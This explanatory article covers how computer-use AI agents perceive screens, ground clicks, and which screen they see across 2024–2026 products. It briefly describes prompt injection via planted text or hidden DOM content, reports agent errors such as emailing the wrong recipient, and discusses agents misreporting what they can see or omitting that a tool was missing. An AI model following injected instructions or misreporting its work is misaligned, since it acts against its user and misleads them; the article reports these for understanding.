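# Computer-use AI agents and the limits of what they can see

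## What is a computer-use agent, and how does it differ from a chat assistant?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, meaning the windows, menus and buttons that people use. A person describes a task in ordinary language. The agent looks at the screen, clicks or types something, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or needs something from the user. It is built around a large language model that can interpret images as well as text, often one closely related to the model behind a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

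A chat assistant affects the world only through the text or files it returns to its user. If the user wants to move a meeting, a chat assistant can explain which buttons to press or draft a note to the other guests, while a computer-use agent can open the calendar and move the meeting itself.

Developers build most software for people, and much of it has no separate way for another program to control it. An agent that works through the screen, with a pointer and keyboard, can in principle use any of it. But the screen shows only part of what the computer is doing, and the agent has to base its actions on that part.

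Researchers define computer-use agents slightly differently. *Learn from Weaknesses* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) defines one as a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) that perceives a screen and issues actions to complete a task. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also includes agents that never look at a screen and instead type commands into a shell, the text window programmers use to control a computer. Many commercial products use both the screen and the shell. The narrower definition is more useful here because most of the difficulties peculiar to these agents come from the screen.

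### One cycle of the loop

A computer-use agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and images and produces output, but it cannot press a key on its own. The harness, the software around the model, captures the screen, sends the image to the model, and carries out the action the model returns.

Suppose a user with a web calendar open writes, "Move Thursday's budget review from 3 pm to 4 pm." The cycle begins when the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. Some harnesses also supply text. They may send the accessibility tree, a structured list of an interface's controls that operating systems and browsers provide to screen readers for blind users. They may also use the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal structure of a web page, which includes parts that the page does not display. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*,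 Willison (2026) describes how ChatGPT Work, a recent OpenAI product, opened Willison's website when asked and ran a short script that extracted the headings from the DOM instead of reading them from an image. The observation is whatever the harness gives the model about the computer at one step.

Next the model decides what to do. In the format that Kim and colleagues use, its output has three parts: a passage of reasoning (the review is the blue block in the Thursday column, and a click should open its details), a short description of the intended action (open the budget review), and a command that the harness can execute, such as a left click at a particular pair of screen coordinates. The command consists of a function (the click) and its parameters (the coordinates). Researchers call the task of locating the intended control on the screen "grounding."

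Kim and colleagues use this structure to sort mistakes by comparing a small agent's command with a stronger agent's at the same step. If the small agent picks a different function, such as typing instead of clicking, they count a planning error. If it picks the same function with different parameters, they count an execution error. The sorting is rough, since clicking the trash icon instead of the pencil icon beside it counts as an execution error whether the model misjudged the position or meant to delete the entry.

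The harness performs the click, and the calendar may open a panel with the meeting's details. The harness then takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. Opening the editing form, changing the time and saving take a few more rounds. According to OpenAI, the model behind Operator, the agent it launched in January 2025, repeats this loop until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs input from the user.

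The agent uses the new capture to check whether its click worked. Wang and colleagues compare this to feedback in control theory, where a controller that never measures its results cannot correct its errors, so they accumulate. Agents that type commands get a fairly clear signal because the shell returns an exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. An agent using an on-screen calendar has to infer from the picture whether the block is now at 4 pm. The loop can fail even when feedback is available, and Wang and colleagues use the term feedback blindness for cases in which the model receives evidence that a step failed but continues with its earlier plan.

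### Partial observability

Suppose the final screenshot shows the budget review at 4 pm on Thursday, as the user wanted. The user also has a doctor's appointment at that time, but it is on a second calendar that the current view hides. The screenshot would look the same if the user were free then. This is an example of partial observability, which means that the observation does not reveal the computer's full state.

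Kim and colleagues treat computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard framework for making decisions on incomplete information. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the computer got into that state. Their rule for choosing actions, joined to the state equation that Wang and colleagues give, comes to this:

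$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = O(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(q, o_t, h_t)$$

- $t$ counts the steps, so $s_1$ is the state at the first step and $s_{t+1}$ the state one step after $s_t$.
- $s_t$ is the hidden state: everything about the computer, and the online services it depends on, that can affect what happens next. It includes the second calendar, unsaved text and programs running in the background.
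- $o_t$ is the observation, and $O$ is the process that produces it from the state, such as taking a screenshot.
- $q$ is the user's instruction.
- $h_t$ is the history, the list of earlier observations and actions $(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
- $\pi$ is the policy, in practice the language model, which turns the instruction, the current observation and the history into an action.
- $a_t$ is that action, for instance a click.
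- $T$ is the transition, the way the computer responds to an action by moving to a new state.

(The letters vary between papers. Kim and colleagues write $s_t$ for the model's description of its intended action, while Wang and colleagues use it for the computer's state, as above.)

The hidden state $s_t$ is not an input to $\pi$. If two different states produce the same observation after the same history, the agent will therefore choose the same action in both, even when that action is right for only one of them. More precisely, because a language model's output can vary from run to run, the probability of each action is the same in both states.

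History narrows the gap, which is why Kim and colleagues include all of it. If the agent looked at the second calendar at step 3, that screenshot is still part of $h_t$ at step 10, and the agent can take the appointment into account. But the history contains only what earlier screenshots showed, and it can be out of date if, for example, a colleague has since edited the calendar. In the equation for $T$, only the agent's own actions change the state, so a fuller version would need another term for everything else that happens on the computer. The agent can also act in order to see more, by scrolling down or opening a menu. Wang and colleagues recommend low-effort exploratory steps like these before any step with serious consequences.

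Agents also have trouble when the same state produces different observations, as when a calendar looks different on a smaller display or after a software update. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, varied the software version, operating system and screen resolution and found that success rates consistently fell, by up to 51 percent in relative terms.

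### What changes when an assistant acts

In August 2026, OpenAI's agent, ChatGPT Work, differed from its chat assistant, Chat, mostly in the harness and what it let the model access. GPT-5.6 models were available in both, but the cloud version of Work had features that Chat lacked, including a full browser, code that could reach the internet, files that persisted between sessions, and prompts that ran on a schedule. These differences are more informative than OpenAI's guidance on which tasks suit each product. As Willison reports it, that guidance is to use Chat for answers, explanations and short drafts, and Work for tasks with a clear outcome, such as a slide deck or an analysis. Willison found this almost useless because he had used Chat for all of those things for years.

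With that reach, a mistake no longer stays in the conversation. If a chat assistant gets a date wrong, the user has a chance to notice before doing anything with it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) contains an early measurement of what happens otherwise. Before adding safeguards, the company ran Operator on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

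- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It removed labels from emails in bulk, in two separate cases.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

The figure is a poor guide to current agents because the model dates from January 2025 and a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin (the true error rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 21 percent). The list of errors is more relevant today. They all arose in everyday tasks, without an attacker.

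Whether someone can undo an error depends on more than the software. A user can correct a reminder in seconds, but has to notice the mistake before the dose is due. In the calendar example, saving the new time may send an update to every guest, and moving the meeting back sends a second update without recalling the first. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a "Confirm Delete" button exactly like a "Next" button. In the notation above, both are left clicks that differ only in their coordinates, so the form of the action doesn't show that one is dangerous. Typed commands are riskier still, because a single line can erase files without any further prompt. OpenAI responded to these risks mainly with confirmations, in which the agent pauses and asks the user to approve a specific action. Its policy listed deleting calendar events among the actions that needed such a safeguard.

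An agent's user writes the instruction $q$, but the observation $o_t$ may contain content from other people, such as a stranger's email, a product review or a meeting invitation. The model processes all of it together. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants instructions in that content, as text or images, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. A chat assistant that searches the web has some of the same exposure, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledges that a successful attack can do more harm when the system can take direct action.

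How much harm an agent can do depends largely on which accounts it can reach. To change a calendar entry through a website, the agent needs a browser signed in to the user's account, and the website will usually give the agent's clicks the same authority as the user's own. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, such access allowed that product to read emails and files, share those files and modify account settings. On the same page, OpenAI advised users against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

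Private information can also leak without any attack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the agent might type personal details into an online form when the user did not expect to share them. OpenAI tried eight tasks with a high risk of this and saw no leaks, but eight tasks are too few to rule out a failure rate of around 30 percent on tasks of that kind.

A chat user can check each reply before asking for the next, but an agent may take dozens of actions between two messages from its user. Kim and colleagues stopped their agents after 50 steps, and OpenAI allowed Operator up to 400 in one set of tests. Even a small error rate matters over that many steps. If each step went right 99 times in 100, and the agent never recovered from a mistake, it would complete a 50-step task about 60 percent of the time and a 400-step task about 2 percent.

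Agents do recover from mistakes, since each new screen capture gives them a chance to notice the last one, but the repair can also go wrong. When OpenAI tested Operator on writing code in ordinary text editors, editing errors sometimes compounded until the agent used up its remaining time trying to fix them. Wang and colleagues also warn of goal drift, in which the growing record of intermediate steps crowds out the original instruction. They argue by analogy with control theory and do not measure how often goal drift happens.

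### Products from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic released a beta of computer use for Claude in October 2024. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it was a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States.

Operator lasted about half a year as a separate product. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent, which had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and direct connections to services such as Gmail. The agent could therefore get the same information in several ways. In OpenAI's launch example, it could look up the user's calendar through a direct connection and reserve the visual browser for websites designed for people. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and its help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work.

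Atlas, a web browser that could carry out tasks for its user, was also short-lived. Stan (2026) reported on July 10, 2026, in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, that OpenAI had launched Atlas in October 2025 and announced its end nine months later. According to OpenAI's notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026.

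The replacement, ChatGPT Work, arrived with the announcement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (July 9, 2026) describes it as an agent that can stay with a project for hours and run scheduled tasks while the user is away. On a desktop computer, it can also click and type in the user's own programs in the background. Stan adds that the desktop app came with a built-in browser and a separate cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Willison distinguishes a version of ChatGPT Work that runs in the cloud from one that works directly on the user's machine, so the name covers at least two products. It is unclear which plans include them, because OpenAI's launch post put the desktop version on every plan, including the free one, while Willison wrote seven weeks later that both versions required a subscription of at least $20 a month.

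OpenAI presented dots in late September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as always-on agents. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Twenty months earlier, Operator paused on certain websites, including email services, whenever its user became inactive or left the page. In October 2026, GitHub added desktop control to its programming assistant, Copilot.

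## What does the model receive when it looks at a screen?

The harness usually shows the model the computer through one or more of four channels: a screenshot, the accessibility tree, the DOM and the output of commands. In the calendar example, the agent might open the form for editing the budget review, where the Save button does nothing because a required field is empty. The channel largely determines whether the model can find this out.

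### The four channels

A screenshot is a picture of the display or of one window. It shows layout, colors, charts, photographs and anything else a program draws, but very little about how the controls work. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *TACTILE* that a picture can show the word "Send" without revealing whether it belongs to an active button. Many programs turn inactive buttons gray, so a model can often guess, but some designers also use gray for buttons that work.

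A screenshot also leaves out anything covered by another window and any part of a page or document outside the viewport, the area currently drawn in its window. If the calendar form is long, the error message beside the empty field may be out of view. A still image has no sound or movement either. Harnesses differ in how much they capture. Some deliberately leave out certain applications, and others capture only the browser's viewport. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that this can miss dropdown menus, because the operating system sometimes draws the menu instead of the web page. The model then seems to fail at a simple task because it can't see the menu.

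The accessibility tree describes controls in words. An entry can give a control's role, name, current value, position and state, along with the actions it supports. The entry for the Save button might read "button, Save, disabled." The harness can also press a button through the operating system, without placing a pointer on it.

The tree's quality depends on how well the program's developers described their interface. Liu and colleagues report that real trees are often incomplete, out of date or misleading. They say an agent may still need the picture for canvases (areas where a program draws its own graphics, such as a map), remote desktops, video-editor timelines, and buttons that consist only of an image. A desktop program's tree may also contain hundreds or thousands of entries, many of them decorative or off-screen, so harnesses shorten the list and may cut an entry the agent needs.

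When a dialog box opens, it usually blocks the controls behind it until it closes. According to *A11y-Compressor* (2026), an accessibility tree flattened into a plain list does not explicitly separate the dialog's controls from the blocked ones, so an agent may try to use a blocked button. An agent with a screenshot is unlikely to make that mistake, but it cannot see what the dialog covers.

The DOM exists only for web pages. It includes text far below the viewport and usually records whether a button is disabled. A canvas appears in it as a single element, with none of the drawing's content. Some sites add rows to a long list only as the user scrolls, so the DOM doesn't contain the later rows until then. Attackers can also hide instructions in the parts of the DOM that the page does not display. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, cautions that neither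 the DOM nor the accessibility tree always reflects the complete or current state of a page.

Command output is the text a program returns when the agent types a command. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives its model the current screenshot together with any output and error messages from the last command. A file name in this text arrives letter for letter, with no risk that the model misreads a small font. But the output covers only what the agent requested, and an ordinary shell command would give no information about a Save button in a browser tab.

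An agent that uses every channel at once still misses some information. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a permission prompt may appear after the agent has made its plan, and that some information becomes visible only after an action succeeds.

Many recent agents work from screenshots alone, mainly because every platform can supply them. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its software can also supply accessibility trees, but all the main experiments used screenshots because the trees vary by platform and application and are sometimes unavailable. In some tasks, an Android phone's screen appears in a window on a desktop computer, and the agent operates both devices from there. The desktop's accessibility tree would probably contain little information about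 the phone's controls.

### The same tasks through different channels

Screenshots work everywhere, but agents that rely on them have generally finished fewer tasks than agents that also get structured text. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference. It tests agents on 135 administrative tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment, in imitations of a hospital records system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. In the researchers' own harness, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 14.8 percent of the tasks when given screenshots and 51.9 percent when given the accessibility tree.

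Two features of the experiment favored the tree. The researchers had given every control a clean, stable identifier, which they acknowledge real hospital and insurance sites rarely do. The tree also covered the whole page, so the agent seldom had to scroll. The harness mattered too. With Anthropic's own computer-use software, the same model finished 36.3 percent of the tasks from screenshots, which closed more than half of the apparent gap between screenshots and the tree.

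Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, found a smaller gap on 152 tasks in Russian-language imitations of shops, travel sites and a document store. The model Qwen3.8-27B completed 73.7 to 76.3 percent of the tasks in three harnesses that supplied the DOM and a screenshot, and 48.0 percent in one that supplied only screenshots. The screenshot-only agent took an average of 17 steps per task, against 10 or 11 for the others, but finished slightly sooner (74 seconds against 83 to 91). Each figure comes from a single run, and the harnesses differed in more than their input.

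On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 78.9 percent of tasks in its best harness without receiving any pictures, so page structure evidently provided most of the information these tasks required. Fara-1.5-9B, a small model specialized in computer use, reached 63.8 percent from screenshots alone, well above the larger general model, so training can apparently recover part of what an agent loses without the DOM.

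Liu and colleagues added the accessibility tree and text recognition to the inputs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Text recognition finds written words in a screenshot and reports their positions. On macOS tasks with a limit of 100 steps, the agent's success rate rose from 41.1 to 50.0 percent. It rose from 45.2 to 55.3 percent in programs with good accessibility data, and from 27.8 to 33.3 percent in programs with poor data. The smaller gain in the second group is what one would expect if much of the improvement came from the tree.

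Pictures can also use a lot of tokens, the units of text or image data that a model processes. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) compared agents using the same language model on 45 tasks in Canvas, software that universities use to run courses. OdoBot, which works from the page's structure, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time and used about 900,000 tokens. WebVoyager, which works from screenshots, succeeded less often and used about 4.6 million. But OdoBot struggled with quizzes and surveys, where a new element often replaces an old one at the same position in the page's structure.

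### Downscaling and coordinate conversion

The screenshot that reaches the model is often much smaller than the one the harness took, because models only accept images up to a certain size. In May 2026, Anthropic listed limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 megapixels in total for its Claude 4.6 models. The limits for Claude Opus 4.7 were 2,576 pixels and 3.75 megapixels.

Anthropic's undated documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, gives an example. A 16-inch MacBook Pro produces a capture of 3456 × 2234 pixels, and Claude Code shrinks it to roughly 1372 × 887 before sending it. Both sides shrink by the same factor:

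$$\frac{3456}{1372} \approx \frac{2234}{887} \approx 2.52$$

The model receives about 16 percent of the original pixels. Text 24 pixels high in the capture arrives about 9.5 pixels high.

The model then picks a point on the small image, and the harness has to convert it back:

$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{image}} \cdot \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{image}}}, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = y_{\text{image}} \cdot \frac{H_{\text{screen}}}{H_{\text{image}}}$$

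Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the full capture and of the small image. A click at (686, 443) on the small image lands near (1728, 1116) on the full one, which is the middle of the screen. The conversion also enlarges errors, so 5 pixels on the small image become about 13 on the full one. In a menu whose entries are 24 pixels high, each entry's edge is 12 pixels from its center, so a 5-pixel vertical error on the small image is enough to select the neighboring entry.

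On a Mac, coordinates may need a further conversion. Screenshots often have twice the resolution of the pointer's coordinate system, in which case (1728, 1116) in the screenshot corresponds to (864, 558) for the pointer. Liu and colleagues describe mixing up these coordinate systems as a common failure.

Errors also arise when a developer sends an image that exceeds the limit. Anthropic's servers shrink it without notice, but the harness still interprets the model's coordinates as positions in the original. For example, a 1920 × 1080 screenshot sent to a Claude 4.6 model would shrink to about 1430 × 804. If the model answered in the smaller image's coordinates, each click would land only about three quarters of the way from the top left corner to its target. Anthropic calls this kind of mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions, and advises developers to shrink the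 image themselves so that they know the scaling factor.

Shrinking a screenshot removes detail that correct coordinate conversion cannot restore. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 image. The model may be unable to tell whether the box is checked, let alone click it.

### Grounding and ScreenSpot-Pro

Grounding is the step in which the model locates the intended control on the screen. It can fail even when the model has already determined which control to click. Researchers test grounding separately from the rest of the agent's work. They give a model a screenshot and an instruction that identifies one control, and the model answers with a point. The answer counts as correct if the point falls inside the rectangle that people have marked around the control.

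ScreenSpot-Pro is a difficult test of this kind, with high-resolution screenshots of professional software full of small controls. It has 1,581 samples from 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). The applications include programs for computer-aided design (CAD), scientific work and programming.

Scores have risen quickly. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.8 percent for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7 percent for the new model without extra tools, compared with 76.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra's unaided score is also higher than the 87.9 percent achieved by the best of the zooming and multi-model methods listed in *MHVF* (October 2026).

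A model that scores 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro still misses about 115 of the 1,581 controls. That error rate does not carry over directly to everyday work, because most buttons are larger than those in the test and an agent can look again after a failed click. The test also leaves out much of what an agent has to do, since the instruction already specifies the control, the screen never changes, and a wrong click has no consequences.

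Small targets account for many of the misses. A model's vision component divides an image into square patches and turns each into a unit of input, so a control smaller than a patch blends with its surroundings. Fu and colleagues tested eight models and found that direct clicks hit about 60 percent of targets that covered at least one patch, but only 7 percent of those that covered less than half of one. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, missed a 23-pixel icon labeled "Chip planner" in all three attempts, but hit it in all three when the researchers enlarged the screenshot one and a half times.

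Image size explains only part of the variation between models, as their results on ScreenSpot-Pro show:

| Model | Image size it accepts | Direct click | With repeated cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.24 megapixels | 74.8% | 87.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 megapixels | 18.3% | 77.5% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.07 megapixels | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,000 pixels on the longer side | 57.4% | 82.3% |
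| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.81 megapixels | 26.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | about 0.65 megapixels | 7.5% | 69.5% |

GLM-5.3-Flash receives more than three times as many pixels as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but does worse on direct clicks. A sharper image evidently helps only if the model can also turn what it recognizes into accurate coordinates.

### Zooming, enlarging and scrolling

The last column of the table comes from GUI-Lens, a method that lets the model zoom in before it clicks. Separate programs first list the text and controls they detect, with the position of each. The model picks a region of the screenshot, and the harness enlarges it. The model then picks a smaller region or proposes a click, and the same model checks each choice against the instruction in a second request. If the check fails, the search starts again from the full screen.

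Most of the improvement came from cropping. When Fu and colleagues removed it in a test on 300 samples, accuracy fell by 10.4 points for GPT-5.5 and by 61.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A short version of the method, with at most two crops and no checking, raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 10.3 points on those samples but took 1.27 times as long as a single direct prediction. An agent that clicked this way throughout a long task would be slowed at every click.

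Zooming in on the wrong part of a screenshot can make a model less accurate. A method called ZoomClick enlarges the area around the model's first guess, which may leave out the target if the guess is far off. On OSWorld-G, a grounding test with ordinary 1080p screenshots, ZoomClick lowered the accuracy of all three models that Fu and colleagues tried, with GLM-5.3-Flash falling from 68.0 to 43.5 percent.

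Icons remain harder than text even after zooming, because they have no words to match against the instruction. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), a method that concentrates on selected regions raised the model Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in CAD programs from 14.1 to 40.6 percent, but the model still missed most of them.

Commercial tools include zooming as well. In November 2026, the documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* described an action that captures a chosen region at full resolution. The model must still give click coordinates for the full screenshot, not the enlarged image. Anthropic also tried two simpler ideas, cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it, but neither consistently improved clicking in its internal tests.

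Users can also make the content itself larger. Claude Code has no setting for the size of the images it sends, so Anthropic advises users to enlarge text and controls inside the program. Doubling the size of the 24-pixel text from the earlier example would make it about 19 pixels in the image the model receives. But less of the content would then fit on the screen.

That trade-off can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday Windows tasks. The model completed 78.3 percent of them normally, but only 28.3 percent when it had to work through a view magnified to 150 percent. At that magnification, a full-screen magnifier shows about 44 percent of the screen's area at a time. The researchers wanted to approximate how people with low vision use a computer, so the result probably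 overstates how much larger text would hurt performance in a browser, where a page can rearrange itself to fit the window.

Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts for tiny controls, since pressing a key requires no aim. But they work poorly as a full substitute for the mouse. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 41.7 percent of the tasks when limited to the keyboard.

An agent usually scrolls to see content outside the viewport. A web page 5,000 pixels long takes seven screenshots to read in a window 720 pixels high, and each one adds time and data to process. The agent also has to remember what has scrolled out of view. Bedi and colleagues' agents typically saw only their recent steps. They could keep notes, but they often failed to write down key details and later needed information they no longer had. An agent can avoid much of the scrolling if the harness supplies the text of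 the whole page.

### Combining the screen with commands

An agent can often avoid using the screen. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats screen control as its broadest and slowest option. It first looks for a direct connection to the service, then considers a shell command, then a browser extension. It falls back on the screen for programs that none of these can reach. A single shell command can rename 200 files, which would take hundreds of clicks in a file manager.

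Simply adding a shell to an agent trained to click may not help. When Chen, Niu and colleagues tried this with four existing agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs, the agents' success rates fell by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. Some agents hardly used the shell. EvoCUA-32B, for example, issued commands in only 0.15 percent of its steps. The success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B fell even further, from 38.8 to 18.4 percent. Its runs also became shorter, which the researchers attribute to early failure.

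They then trained that small model to combine clicks and commands, first on 5,000 recorded examples, some with only clicks, some with only commands and some with both, and then on 3,000 tasks whose results a program could check. To decide which tasks favored commands, the researchers ran each task 16 times with the screen alone, 16 with commands alone and 16 with both. The training rewarded the model for using commands on tasks where they clearly helped and avoiding them elsewhere, and penalized commands that failed to run.

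The resulting agent completed 53.6 percent of OSWorld tasks in an average of 14.0 steps. A version with comparable training but no shell completed 50.4 percent in 22.1 steps. The shell therefore reduced the number of steps by more than a third and modestly increased the share of tasks completed. About 11.5 percent of the trained agent's commands still failed to run.

A mistaken command can do more damage than a mistaken click, but Chen, Liu and colleagues observe that commands are often easier to audit. A log can preserve the exact command, whereas the entry for a click may contain only a pair of coordinates, which mean little without the screenshot the agent was looking at.

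## Whose screen does the agent see, the user's or its own?

A screenshot can come from the user's own computer or from a machine in a data center that the user never looks at. The chat window may look the same in both cases, so users can easily assume that the agent sees what they see. Companies offer four main arrangements:

- The agent controls the user's desktop and works in the programs installed there. Claude Code could do this on Macs in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* (June 2026) describes the same ability in Codex.
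- The agent works through an extension in the user's own browser. Anthropic and OpenAI both make one for Chrome.
- The agent uses a browser built into the assistant's app. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* covers ChatGPT's version as of July 2026. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, an undated help page, covers the one in Claude's desktop app.
- The agent uses a cloud browser on the provider's computers. ChatGPT Work has one, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes it as of about October 2026.

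| Arrangement | What the agent sees | What the user sees | Whose sign-ins it uses | Does it work while the user is away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop control | Windows of the programs the user has allowed | The desktop, though Claude Code hides other programs while it works | The user's own, in the allowed programs | Only while the computer stays on |
| Browser extension | Pages in the user's own browser | The same pages | The user's own | Only while the computer and browser stay on |
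| Built-in browser | Pages in the app's browser | The same pages, inside the app | Separate ones, though Claude's version can import the user's | Only while the app stays open |
| Cloud browser | Pages in the remote browser | Progress reports in the chat, and the live page during a takeover | Separate ones, which it keeps for later tasks | Yes, even if the user's computer is off |

The model usually runs on the provider's servers in all four arrangements, but the location of the screen differs. With Claude's built-in browser, for example, the session runs in the cloud but the browser is on the user's computer, so a user can start a task at a desk and steer it from a phone as long as the desktop app stays open and online. With the Chrome extension, the app can be closed, but the session still needs a connection to the desktop computer. In either case, closing a laptop would normally interrupt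 the web part of the task.

A cloud browser keeps working while the user is away, but it pauses whenever it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. A task started before bed may therefore stop at a sign-in page a minute later.

The user doesn't always choose which browser the agent uses. ChatGPT decides when to use the cloud browser, and may use a direct connection to a service instead. If the user's preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells the user and switches to the other one. It asks first only if the user requested a browser by name. The switch can matter a great deal because the two browsers may not both be signed in to the user's accounts.

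### "Fix the error on my screen"

In the calendar example, the user has the form for the budget review open in Chrome. The site won't save the new time and shows a message that a required field is empty. The user writes, "Fix the error on my screen."

The Chrome extension is the best fit because it works on the page the user already has open, in the account they are signed in to, so the agent can read the message and fill in the field. In ChatGPT's version, the chat can open beside the page, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* suggests asking about the page there instead of copying its contents into a new conversation.

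An agent with desktop control can also see the error if the user lets it use Chrome. But the request doesn't name a program, and both Claude Code and Codex ask for access to one or a few programs at a time, so the agent may have to ask where the error is before it can look. In May 2026, Claude Code could view browsers but not click or type in them. It could read the error message, but it would need Anthropic's Chrome extension to fill in the field. Codex could work in the browser directly.

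The built-in browser shows the error only if the user opened the calendar there. In that case, the user and ChatGPT see the same page, and the user can turn on an annotation mode, select the field and attach a comment to show which error they mean.

If the form is open in Chrome instead, the agent can load the same calendar in the built-in browser and ask the user to sign in. This gives the agent access to the same account, but in a fresh copy of the page. The unsaved edit exists only in the Chrome tab, so the new copy shows the meeting at 3 pm, with no error message. The agent would have to repeat the edit to bring up the error.

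A cloud browser has the same problem, and the user isn't watching its screen. The agent might load the calendar, find nothing wrong and report that there is no error. The report would accurately describe the agent's screen rather than the user's. It may be harder to catch than a wholly invented answer, because the agent can support it with a real screenshot.

In three of the four arrangements, the agent can't see errors outside the browser. If a spreadsheet program can't save a file because the disk is full, only an agent with desktop control can see the error message. In the other three, the user has to describe the message or upload an image of it. Even then, an agent in a cloud browser can't free space on the user's disk. It can only explain what to do, as a chat assistant would.

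Desktop control can also give agents limited access to terminals, which particularly affects programmers. Claude Code leaves the terminal window it runs in out of its screenshots, and Codex cannot operate terminal programs through the screen. The user can usually copy the text of a terminal error and share it with the agent. Both agents can also run commands themselves, so they can often rerun the one that failed and read its output.

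Mac users can share a window with OpenAI's ChatGPT app without giving it control of that window. When the user presses both Command keys, the app attaches the frontmost window to the chat as an "Appshot," containing a screenshot and any text the window's program makes available. An ordinary uploaded screenshot lacks this text, which is useful because small print may become unreadable when the harness shrinks the image.

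Either kind of image records a single moment. The agent cannot scroll or open menus in it, or see whether the error has gone after the user follows its advice. If the image cuts off the second line of the error message, the agent has to ask for another image.

An agent that cannot see the user's error should say which screen it can see, then ask for what it needs. A good reply from an agent in a cloud browser would be, "I can see my own browser, but not your screen. Which program shows the error, and what does the message say? You can also attach a screenshot." If the agent reproduces the problem in its own browser, it should say that it is looking at a separate copy of the page. After giving advice based on an uploaded image, it should ask the user to check the result instead of reporting that the error is fixed.

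### How often models misdescribe what they can do

A model can't tell from its training alone whether it will see the user's screen or its own. GPT-6 Astra, for example, powers both Codex on a user's computer and dots, which have their own computers in the cloud. The harness has to supply this information through its instructions and tools. The user's wording can also mislead the model, since "the error on my screen" implies that the agent can see it.

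OpenAI reports in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its capabilities or affordances, meaning the actions its surroundings make possible. It also lists scores of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark." These scores fit the threefold difference and probably come from the same test, but OpenAI does not confirm this. It also does not describe the tasks, so it is unclear whether any of them involved a claim to see the user's screen.

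OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the model's final message failed to mention that the tool was missing. With both models at maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate was slightly higher, between 2.5 and 3.3 percent, when OpenAI gave it simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year.

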